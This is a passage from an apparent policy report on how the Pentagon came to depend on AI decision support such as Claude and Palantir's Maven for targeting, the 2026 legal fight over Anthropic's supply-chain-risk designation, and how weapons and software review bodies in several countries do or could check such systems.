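As the court describes the terms, neither restriction covered decision support, so staff could use Claude to help prepare a list of targets for people to approve. The two sides were arguing about autonomous weapons, but the military was using Claude in work where a person formally decides. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have limited that use. Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly than the court does. In a television interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said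 that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development.

### Six months to remove Claude

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous, while the second implied it was indispensable.

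Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Agencies "like the Department of War" got six months to phase out Claude.

Several civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no complete list of what relied on Claude when the ban came. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, 180 days later.

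The military kept using Claude in the meantime. In late March the Washington Post reported that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and was still being used to support the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. CNBC also reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the war after the talks collapsed. Neither report establishes which tasks Claude did.

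This is probably the best public evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude. If officials believed that a hostile company might sabotage the model during combat, and their staffs could easily have worked without it, they had good reason to switch it off before the first strikes. But officials may never have believed sabotage was a risk. The district court thought they had not, and found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. If the court was right, the six months may show only ordinary caution about changing software during a war. The civilian agencies' faster exit is also weak evidence, because many of them used Claude for office work, where a week's disruption is tolerable.

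The ban was narrower in practice than Hegseth's announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later told the district court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. Under the designation in that case, they could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national-security system, unless the Defense Department separately told them not to. The government was apparently also willing to use a banned supplier when it had no equal substitute. Some agencies wanted Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which is good at finding weaknesses in software and which Michael called "a separate national security moment". The court cites news reports from April that the National Security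 Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy it.

Changing models took longer than planned. Maven switched early, but about a tenth of the classified work had not switched after six months, and the department expected to finish by October, at least a month after its deadline. Nobody has explained whether the remaining work was the hardest part or just the least urgent.

No published estimate gives the money or working hours needed to replace Claude, but the court's description of how it reached military networks shows some of the steps that take time. Cloud providers and the department test the security of each new model. Evaluators then give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. A replacement from another company would need similar tests before engineers could connect it to other software. Nobody seems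 to have measured how long users then take to learn what errors it makes.

### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The table compares the cases. The first case's details come from the district court's order, and the second's come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

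| Point | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A statute on buying technology for national-security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation for the time being, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
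| Claim of retaliation | Accepted: the government punished Anthropic for its criticism | Rejected |
| Anthropic's influence on Claude | It cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery | It trains the model and could in theory supply updates |

The Pentagon needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of its own work. The appeals court's majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the military needed done.

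The courts' views of the technology conflict less than they seem to. The district court was describing a static model already on a military network, which Anthropic can't update like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before accepting. The appeals court was more concerned with the next model. A department that wants current AI has to keep accepting new versions, and each one gives the supplier another chance to change how the model behaves.

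This reasoning applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. OpenAI and xAI also train their models and deliver new ones. If control over training is a danger in itself, the Pentagon still had the problem after it replaced Claude.

Neither ruling addressed whether staffs could have worked without AI, because nobody had asked the courts to. The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere in wartime. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

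On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so far that it could cover any government contractor, according to a Reuters report relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Michael said that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities" or for uses that Anthropic prohibits. His statement does not rule out other uses, and the designation remains in force.

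### Whether one dependence replaced another

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by June the Pentagon was crediting Grok with a part in strikes on 2,000 targets. It is unclear whether Grok took over Claude's work. Just Security does not specify which 96 hours of the war the sworn statement covers. If they were the first four days, Grok was already in Maven when Hegseth issued the ban, so the Pentagon had a second model available. If they came later, the Pentagon brought a new model into live targeting in less than four months, during a war, which would have left staff very little time to learn where the model goes wrong.

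The Pentagon now depends less on any single developer of language models because it has agreements with eight companies. It has also shown that it can change models in Maven, its main targeting platform, without stopping a campaign. A second change would probably be quicker, because engineers have already had to separate Maven from one model. Hegseth's demand that contracts allow all lawful uses also gives a new supplier fewer contractual grounds to object.

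Palantir's Maven, by contrast, stayed in place throughout, and the change of models depended on it. Bloomberg reported that several former senior US officers work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running on secure networks. When Minab exposed a gap in how staff used Maven, Palantir built the new check. The Pentagon has never had to find out how long replacing Palantir would take. Six months for one language model is a poor guide, because a model is only one component of Maven.

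The break also affected suppliers' willingness to object. A supplier that knows its product's weaknesses can act as one of Feaver's "fire alarms". Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which is the kind of information a review body would want. A supplier is a poor substitute for such a body because it is unelected, has its own commercial interests, and in this case could not see how the military used its product. Even so, other companies have now seen the government try to cut a supplier off from every military contractor after a disagreement over terms, which gives them good reason to keep similar doubts to themselves.

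Anthropic's removal seems to have shown that the Pentagon could work without one company's model, given six months or more and other models to use. It did not test whether people could do the work themselves, because the department never had to run its targeting without a language model. There is no public account of Centcom or any other headquarters trying to prepare a day's target list without Maven.

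## How standing review bodies have worked

No government seems to have a permanent body that measures how much its military headquarters depend on AI. The closest evidence comes from bodies that do related work, such as checking that weapons are lawful, testing software or reducing civilian deaths. One has existed for more than 50 years, and another lost over three quarters of its staff in nine months.

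### Sweden's delegation for arms projects

Sweden created its Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects in 1974, three years before states agreed on Article 36. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2009), a Swedish diplomat, Tornberg, told a UN meeting in November 2007 that the government elects the delegation's eight members, who include lawyers, members of the armed forces, medical staff and weapons engineers. Under the Swedish constitution the government cannot influence their decisions, although it hears appeals against them.

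A 2007 ordinance obliges the Swedish armed forces, the procurement agency, the defence research agency and others to report all weapon projects to Sweden's review delegation. The delegation studies the documents and approves the project or withholds approval. If a weapon falls short of the law, the delegation urges the agency that reported it to change the design or limit its use, but it has no power to compel the agency. In 2017 the delegation was completing two or three reviews a year. This account comes from the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that relies on governments' own answers to a questionnaire.

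The two accounts differ on whether the delegation can open a case by itself. Tornberg said it could undertake any review it considered necessary, while Boulanin and Verbruggen write that a request triggers the review. Tornberg was describing the 1994 order, so the new ordinance may have removed this power, or the delegation may still have it and seldom use it. The power would be the delegation's most useful one for addressing gradual dependence on AI, because an agency is unlikely to request a review of its own staff's fading skills.

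The delegation's access to information is also limited. It works from the agency's documents, though it can ask for more if the test results look unscientific or hard to interpret. Its technology experts come from the same procurement and research agencies that must report their projects to it. A small country may have few other people who understand the weapons, but relying on these experts makes the delegation less independent than its legal status suggests.

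Outsiders can see more of the Swedish review body's work than is usual in this field. Swedish law lets anyone request the record of the body's decisions, except for classified parts. Tornberg told the UN meeting that the public should also be able to ask a review body to open a case.

The delegation still exists. The Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects* lists the delegation's remit as studies, development, new purchases and modifications of "weapons or methods of combat". Modifications would include software updates to a weapon, but a new version of a program that ranks targets would count only if somebody first decided that the program was a weapon or a method of combat.

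The delegation's results are much less clear. If the pace of 2017 was typical, it has completed more than 100 reviews, but neither Tornberg nor the survey gives the number of weapons it rejected or changed.

### Other European review bodies

Several of Sweden's neighbours have similar bodies, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe some useful differences, as of 2017.

The Dutch defence minister set up an advisory commission in 1978. A working group investigates each weapon, the commission agrees on an opinion, and the minister's decision then binds the armed forces. The commission has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. It also tells the requesting office early if a negative opinion is likely, so the office can withdraw the request or propose something else. A count of formal rejections would therefore understate the commission's influence. Some opinions require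 a new review after a set time, which would suit software well.

Belgium's commission, founded in 2002, has six permanent members, all from the defence ministry, including a military doctor. The chief of defence usually follows its advice but is not bound by it. Before a case reaches the commission, the head of the ministry's legal department decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare. A targeting program could easily be judged to be none of these, and the commission might then never hear of it.

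Germany's definition is broader. Its steering group, established in 2015, reviews any object that "directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities", even if the object is not a weapon. That seems to describe Maven fairly well, although German officials decide case by case whether to review systems that also have civilian uses.

Norway comes closest to covering decision support explicitly. Its rules require a legal assessment of systems that support operational planning, and a new assessment if circumstances change significantly. Its review committee must meet at least twice a year.

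All of these bodies ask whether a system is lawful. A lawful program that a headquarters can no longer work without would pass their review, so even the Norwegian rule would need an extra question about what the staff can do by hand.

### France's Defence Ethics Committee

France has a defence ethics committee that can ask broader questions. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, announced it in April 2019 and convened it for the first time in January 2020. It has 18 members, both civilian and military, and its first chair was Bernard Pêcheur, a senior administrative judge. It advises the minister, who does not have to follow its advice.

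Its first opinion, in December 2020, concerned soldiers whose bodies or minds the army might enhance with drugs or implants. In April 2021 it delivered an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, which divides them into two classes:

- Fully autonomous lethal weapons could change their own rules of operation and choose to use lethal force outside any human chain of command. The committee held that France should not use them.
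- Partially autonomous lethal weapons perform some tasks by themselves, such as tracking or identifying a target, within limits set by a commander. The committee accepted these under conditions concerning command, control of risks, compliance with the law, the competence of users and their confidence in the system.

The opinion comes closest to addressing dependence in its condition on competence, which requires people who understand the weapon but does not address whether they could manage without it. The opinion is also about weapons, so a program that gives an officer a ranked list is outside its main subject.

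The opinion probably changed French policy very little. Parly had already said, in the April 2019 speech announcing the committee, that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. The committee gave this policy a clearer definition and a published argument that civil servants and diplomats can use.

An ethics committee of this kind can consider a technology before anyone signs a contract for it. It is poorly equipped to notice changes at a particular headquarters, because its published opinions cover classes of technology and it has no evident role in inspecting units.

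### The software cross-check for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force has a separate team re-examine the software that helps to control nuclear weapons, rather than relying on the programmers' own tests. This process, called Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, seems to have grown out of work on the Minuteman missile in the 1970s. It is a procedure rather than a standing body, and contractors have done much of the work, but it is still the best precedent for examining software each time it changes.

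1. The team starts with the Pentagon's safety and security standards for nuclear weapons. An accident must not cause a nuclear explosion, and nobody may arm or launch a weapon without a valid order, whether on purpose or by mistake. The team turns these general standards into specific requirements for the system in question.
2. It goes through the software's functions and judges how strongly each one could affect arming, launch or another critical step. The most influential functions get the closest examination.
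3. It writes its own test plan and chooses its own tools. If it borrowed the developer's, it could repeat the developer's mistakes.
4. It analyses the code and runs tests. A developer mostly tries to show that a program works, whereas this team tries to make the program do something forbidden.
5. Security rules restrict who can handle the software, the tools and the results. They protect against sabotage, collusion between insiders and the substitution of a different version after the tests.
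6. The results go to the officials who certify the system as safe to use. If engineers later change certified software, the officials have to consider the change before the new version goes into service.

The process compares each version with the same safety requirements, so a series of small updates cannot shift the baseline unnoticed. The force cannot use the software without certification.

The review's results are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous errors the software teams have found, or whether other tests would have caught them. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear launch, but this is also due to locks, codes and rules that require two people to act together.

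The method would be difficult to apply to AI decision support for two reasons. First, a team can trace a function of conventional code to a requirement and test what it does, but a large language model has no separate piece of code for "rank this truck above that one". Reviewers would have to test its behaviour on many cases and accept some uncertainty. Second, the checks could be too slow. If a cross-check took six months and a supplier released a version every month, the force could either accept two updates a year or use versions that nobody had cross-checked. A limit of two updates a year might be reasonable for the part of a program that proposes targets, but too strict for the part that draws the map.

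The cross-check also covers only the software, not the staff. To measure dependence, a team would need to add a requirement for the staff, such as that a headquarters can still vet 30 targets a day with the program switched off, and check that it is met after each major change.

### The American civilian-harm bodies

The Pentagon's effort to protect civilians is the most closely documented case and the least encouraging. Its plan, published in August 2022, aimed to prevent civilian deaths and respond better when they happened. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by September 2025. A steering committee of senior officials was to oversee the work, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to supply expertise and training. The centre, which Congress had required by law, opened in 2023.

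The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May. It found that the Pentagon had made real progress up to February 2025, changing its manuals, hiring specialists and mostly completing six or seven of the objectives (the report's text and appendix give different counts). A platform for storing reports of civilian harm in a standard form was on schedule to start operating that October.

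The steering committee was weak even in this period. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's chief financial officer co-chaired it, and it met seven times in two years. It did not specify which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, the month of its last meeting, and even then some entries listed only "combatant commands". Offices reported their own progress in a tracking program that one official called incomplete and inaccurate.

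The Joint Staff, the office that supports the country's most senior officers, disputed this criticism, saying it had verified the progress reports. The inspectors could not confirm this because officials in the policy office had refused to let them use the tracking program or observe a committee meeting. Because even the department's own inspector general can be kept out of a committee, a new review body would need its right of access written down in detail.

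### How the work stopped without a decision

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices across the department acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the data platform and for instructors who taught staff to challenge a plan's assumptions. One combatant command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another said the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

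That official's reasoning is understandable, because a headquarters that kept its specialists would have paid for them by itself and might have lost them a month later anyway. A defence minister may therefore be able to stop a review body's work by letting a proposal to abolish it circulate, without having to defend the decision in public.

The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department describes this as a reduction of about two thirds, although by its own figures the reduction was 78 per cent.

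The department's report lists work done after the cuts, including a week-long course in June 2025 on assessing civilian harm and a classified study of that spring's American strikes in Yemen. A description printed in The Intercept (2026), which called what remained "a shell on paper" with no budget or authority, therefore seems too strong. The larger problem may be that nobody has to use the work. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) in July that most of what the remaining staff produced was neither institutionalised nor put into operation.

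### What the law protected

The centre still exists because a statute requires it. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal that requirement. As Just Security explains, the Pentagon could not abolish the centre or its civilian-harm policy by itself, because Congress had required both. The steering committee had no such protection and stopped meeting.

The two sides now disagree about how much the law requires. The under secretary for policy told the inspectors that the department complies because the centre is open and has full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the law gives the centre specific tasks. The cancelled data platform was supposed to support three of the centre's nine statutory purposes. The inspectors warned that the department might not be following a policy that federal law requires, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported this as a possible breach of the law.

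The inspectors recommended a plan showing which staff and tools the department needs to comply. The under secretary saw no need for one. The recommendation is therefore "unresolved", which means the inspectors will keep asking, but they can't order the department to rehire anyone. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers have raised similar concerns in a letter, according to The Intercept (2026). A budget that specifies staff numbers would be a stronger remedy, but it would require a majority in Congress.

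The review also came late. Inspectors showed their preliminary findings to the Joint Staff in July 2025, seven months before the war with Iran, and published them more than ten weeks after it began. Officials could have acted on the findings before publication, but legislators and the public did not have the report when the first strikes took place. One of those strikes hit the school in Minab, whose site no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed.

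A fully staffed centre might not have prevented that strike. There is little basis for estimating how many lives the programme saved, even at its peak. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits departments for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals for the plan and measure its effect. The Pentagon rejected the recommendation. Some officials had told the auditors they did not know what would count as improvement.

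### Civilian protection inside Maven

The centre's work on AI is a further complication. Its staff built a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, so targeting and planning staffs see it on the same screen as everything else. They also built a prototype AI assistant, which the Department of War says cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an exercise with the 18th Airborne Corps.

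The layer is sensible because a busy officer is more likely to look at information already on the screen. However, the department's report gives no error rate for the assistant and does not describe how well the staff could have done the same work without it. If staffs came to rely only on the layer to find schools and hospitals, a failure in Maven would remove both the target list and the information needed to check it. A review body measuring dependence would need to count protective software, even though people are reluctant to criticise a tool that protects civilians.

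The cuts have also made it harder to find out whether AI contributes to civilian deaths. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the congressional human rights commission in September that the military has limited ability to determine this, Military Times reported. She proposed adding AI's involvement to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. A review body could use this information, provided that enough people remained to investigate the incidents.

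### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The president nominates the director, the Senate confirms the choice, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. A major weapon generally cannot go from its first small production run to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The weapon's sponsors therefore can't easily avoid the review, and the reports have often embarrassed them.

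In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The law still requires the director's reports, but with 46 people the office must either give each report less attention or oversee fewer programmes. A legislator who checked only whether the reports arrived might not notice any change for some time.

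The trigger, full production, is also a poor fit for software. It is an important step for missiles because factories then make hundreds of them, but a targeting platform may have 100,000 users without a production run. The office can examine software programmes too, but its strongest legal barrier was designed for manufactured products.

### Two new bodies for AI

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, created two bodies that might have filled some of these gaps. One is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes it as a group of senior national security officials that is to set policy on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The Pentagon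 had to establish the committee by April 2026. It is due to report to Congress in January 2027 and expires at the end of that year.

The other body is a cross-department team that is to assess AI models. The act required the Pentagon to form it by June 2026 under the chief AI officer. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common method of assessment and until January 2028 to apply it to major AI systems already in use. It expires at the end of 2030.

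Neither body seems to have published a list of members, minutes or findings, and there is no public confirmation that either has met. This proves little about the committee, whose first report is not yet due. But the Pentagon has already changed models inside Maven during a war and set a 30-day goal for deploying new ones, while the common method for assessing them is still months away.

Both bodies lack distance from the programmes they would examine. Feinberg, the deputy secretary, would help lead the committee, and he signed the order that made Maven a permanent programme. The chief AI office now oversees Maven and would lead the team that assesses models. These officials have the authority to change course, but they would have to criticise their own decisions. The committee's focus on future AI also limits it, because a staff can become dependent on ordinary software that ranks a list.

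### Comparing the cases

The table uses the five conditions for a working check. It leaves out the European bodies other than Sweden's and France's.

| Body | Independence | Access | Authority | Trigger | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish delegation | High in law, but some experts come from the agencies under review | Agencies' documents, and more on request | Advice | Agencies must report projects | Since 1974 |
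| French ethics committee | Minister appoints and receives advice | Unclear from its opinions | Advice | Mainly questions from the minister | Since 2020 |
| Nuclear cross-check | Separate from the developer | Code and classified requirements | Feeds into a certificate that the force needs | New or changed software | Probably since the 1970s |
| Civilian-harm committee | Department's own leaders | Reports from offices, often unreliable | Could direct offices, rarely did | Its own meetings | No meetings since December 2024 |
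| Civilian protection centre | Inside the Army | Classified operations | Advice and training | Requests and its statutory tasks | Since 2023, with nine staff at last count |
| Operational test office | Director also reports to Congress | Classified tests | Report needed before full production | A weapon's progress towards production | Since 1983, with half its staff |
| AI futures committee | Department's own leaders | Probably extensive | Sets or proposes policy | Deadline in the act | Expires in 2027 |
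| AI assessment team | Led by the office that oversees Maven | Probably extensive | Assesses models | Deadlines in the act | Expires in 2030 |

The table has too few cases to separate the effect of one feature from the others, since the bodies differ in country, purpose, size and political system. It cannot establish, for example, that advisory bodies last longest because they threaten nobody. Sweden's delegation fits that explanation, but the Dutch commission fits less well, because it has lasted nearly as long and its approved opinions become binding orders. The American centre could only advise, and it still lost most of its staff.

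The selection of cases is also misleading. Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey covers nine countries whose authorities answered a questionnaire in 2017. A body abolished before then would not have answered. Old and successful bodies are easier to find than failed ones, so the Swedish and Dutch records probably make survival look more common than it is.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. Congress required the civilian protection centre by law, yet the centre lost 31 of its 40 people, so a statute is not always enough to keep a review body working. Three of the most powerful officials in the Pentagon chaired the steering committee, but their seniority did not give it reliable data or keep it meeting. The nuclear cross-check shows that a military can subject software to a new independent examination when it changes, at least where the stakes are high enough and updates are rare.

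None of this shows that the bodies changed what armed forces did. A country may have a review body because it already takes the law seriously, and its weapons might have been just as lawful without one. The French opinion clearly endorsed what the government had already decided. The Dutch commission offers slightly better evidence of influence, since it attaches conditions to nearly everything it approves and the chief of defence turns them into orders. But an outsider would still need to know which conditions the armed forces would have adopted anyway.

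A new review body for AI could collect better evidence about its own work and staffing from the start. It could record what each program planned to do before the review, what changed afterwards, and how often a minister overruled the findings. It could also publish its staff numbers every quarter. The Pentagon's report on its civilian protection centre for the year to September 2025 dates from 2026, so the public got the official account of the staff cuts months after most of the staff had left.

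## Rules and bills that decide when AI software is reviewed

A review body can act only on the systems that reach it, and written rules determine which systems those are. A good test of such a rule is whether it covers a small update that changes how people work but does not change any weapon. In the example described earlier, an update added a ranking column to a headquarters' targeting program, and the column took over a task from the analysts. The American rules now in force probably would not require a review of this update, either because they cover only weapons or because they don't define which changes matter. Several proposals in Congress would cover more.

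### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

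The directive's strictest requirement is a senior review, which most autonomous weapons have to pass twice.

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon will keep within set limits of time and place, and that its developers have a credible plan for testing it.
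2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The three officials now look at test results, training and whether operators can understand the weapon and switch it off.

The panel has two civilians and a senior officer, but all three belong to the department that wants the weapon. The deputy secretary, currently Feinberg, can waive the panel's review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

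The Pentagon does not publish the panel's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the panel has approved, refused or sent back for changes. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, which should at least give legislators a count.

The directive requires a variant of an approved weapon to go through both stages of review again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the weapon the panel approved. Comparing the variant with the approved weapon, rather than with the most recent version, provides the fixed baseline needed to catch gradual change. But the directive gives no figure for "substantially", and the first to judge whether a change is substantial is likely to be the office that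 runs the programme, which has little reason to volunteer for another review.

The other rule requires engineers who change a weapon's software after its first operational tests to show that its safety features still work and to look for new operating states, which are modes such as searching, tracking or waiting for permission to fire. Each new state must be tested separately. These tests should reveal if an update let a drone go straight from searching to attacking when it lost its radio link, but they would not show that operators had stopped checking the drone's suggestions, because the drone's states would not have changed.

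### Why decision support falls outside

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven only makes recommendations, and a separate aircraft carries out the strike, so Maven most naturally falls outside the directive.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank those already selected. It therefore covers target-ranking software that is part of a missile launcher, but not the same software running on a screen in a headquarters. Even in the launcher, the ranking update would only have to go through the retesting and not the senior panel, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode from the panel's review.

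A lawyer could argue that Maven, the communications network and the aircraft together form one weapon system. This argument gets stronger as the software becomes more closely connected to the weapons. The Pentagon would probably resist it, because accepting it would bring all of Maven's users, even those who only file situation reports, under rules designed for drones and missiles.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 reportedly treats targeting as inherently governmental, American law's term for work so closely tied to the public interest that government personnel must do it instead of contractors. Such a rule could limit what Palantir's employees do at Centcom's headquarters. It would do much less to reduce dependence on Palantir's software, because an officer who approves every target on a list the software has ranked is still a government official making the decision.

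### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. They must do this when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The protocol does not prescribe a review procedure, and states rarely publish their conclusions.

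"New" could mean new to the world or new to the state buying the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses the second, broader meaning in its 2006 guide to these reviews, so a country buying a 20-year-old missile for the first time would have to review it. The guide also calls for a review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function, or modifies one that has already passed review.

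Function is a helpful criterion for some software updates. The ranking column would probably count as a new function, because the program now does something it did not do before.

Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose a program that recognises military lorries mistakes 2 in every 100 civilian buses for lorries, and after retraining it mistakes 6. Its function hasn't changed, but it is now three times as likely to propose a civilian bus as a target. A lawyer given only a description of its function would see no reason for a new review. To see the change, the lawyer would need error rates for both versions, measured on the same images.

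Whether these rules apply to decision-support software is disputed, since a program in a headquarters injures nobody by itself. The argument for covering it is that the terms "means" and "method" are broader than "weapon". Equipment that soldiers use to carry out attacks can be a means of warfare, and striking from machine-compiled lists is arguably a method. Software that ranks targets in a headquarters can affect who dies as much as the sensor in a missile does. A review before use might also find a legal problem that a commander would miss with only a minute to consider each target.

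One argument against reviewing AI targeting software is that radios, maps and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and states can't run a legal review of each one. Another is that commanders must verify every target whatever software they use, so the law already applies when they decide to attack. Reviewers of a program that ranks targets also can't assess blast radius or injuries until somebody chooses a weapon.

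These objections justify limiting which software is reviewed, but they are weak reasons for excluding all of it. A state could review software whose output affects which people or objects its forces attack, or how much harm to civilians they expect, and exempt software such as weather forecasting. The German and Norwegian rules described earlier already tend toward this approach. Elsewhere, as in Belgium, officials can often still exclude software that affects these decisions by finding that it falls outside the definition of what must be reviewed.

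A legal review could still consider dependence on AI, because staff who can't verify targets during an outage might attack without proper checks. A lawyer could therefore approve a program on condition that staff remain able to verify a certain number of targets by hand. No state seems to have published such a condition.

### A scenario study of the Pentagon's software rules

A targeting program that is not a weapon must still follow the Pentagon's rules for buying software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether those rules give a programme office clear enough instructions about AI. They focused on the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department introduced in 2020 so that software could avoid procedures designed for hardware. Under this pathway, an office first plans the programme, writing strategies for buying,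 testing, securing and supporting the software. It then develops and releases the software in short, repeated cycles.

Lugo and Davis used policy scenario analysis because comparing the results of real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal documents. They invented a programme, took it through the planning phase on paper, and noted which documents applied at each step, what the office had to write and who would check it.

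"Targeting AI" is an invented programme that combines optical imagery, radar and reports of intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a person who decides. Its analytical task is based partly on Project Maven, but it runs on equipment near the front line, where connections are poor. The comparison case is a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights, taken through the same steps. A weakness that appeared only in the targeting case would be due to the AI and not to the pathway in general.

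They then rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" meant a rule assigned a duty, required specific content or set a decision point. "Partial" meant the guidance was relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently, and "absent" meant there was no useful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and the rights to use it | Partial | A required record of where training data came from and how well people labelled it |
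| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in separate guidance that an office has to find |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | Set thresholds for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review that checks it |

The flight planner had no comparable problems. A human planner can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather, so ordinary testing is enough to make human oversight work. An analyst can't recalculate a target recommendation in the same way.

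Human oversight received its rating because the pathway does not require an oversight plan, and nobody has to confirm that oversight will work before a programme moves from planning to development. There is no shortage of guidance. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a strategy for applying them in 2022, and these cover accountability, limits on use and the ability to switch a system off. A conscientious manager may plan for oversight and check that it will work anyway, but another office could go ahead with a general statement that a human will be in the loop.

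The rating on updates matters more for gradual dependence. Lugo and Davis warn of "procedural flattening", in which an office treats a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks the change needs. The ranking column could easily enter service this way, because the pathway encourages frequent small releases and has no fixed threshold at which an office must stop and ask for a new approval.

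They credit an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office with filling part of this gap. It recommends contract terms on continued testing, restoring an earlier version and the standards for releasing a new version. However, the memorandum excludes AI that forms part of a national-security system, as a targeting program almost certainly would. An office could adopt the terms voluntarily, but the rating of "partial" may still be generous.

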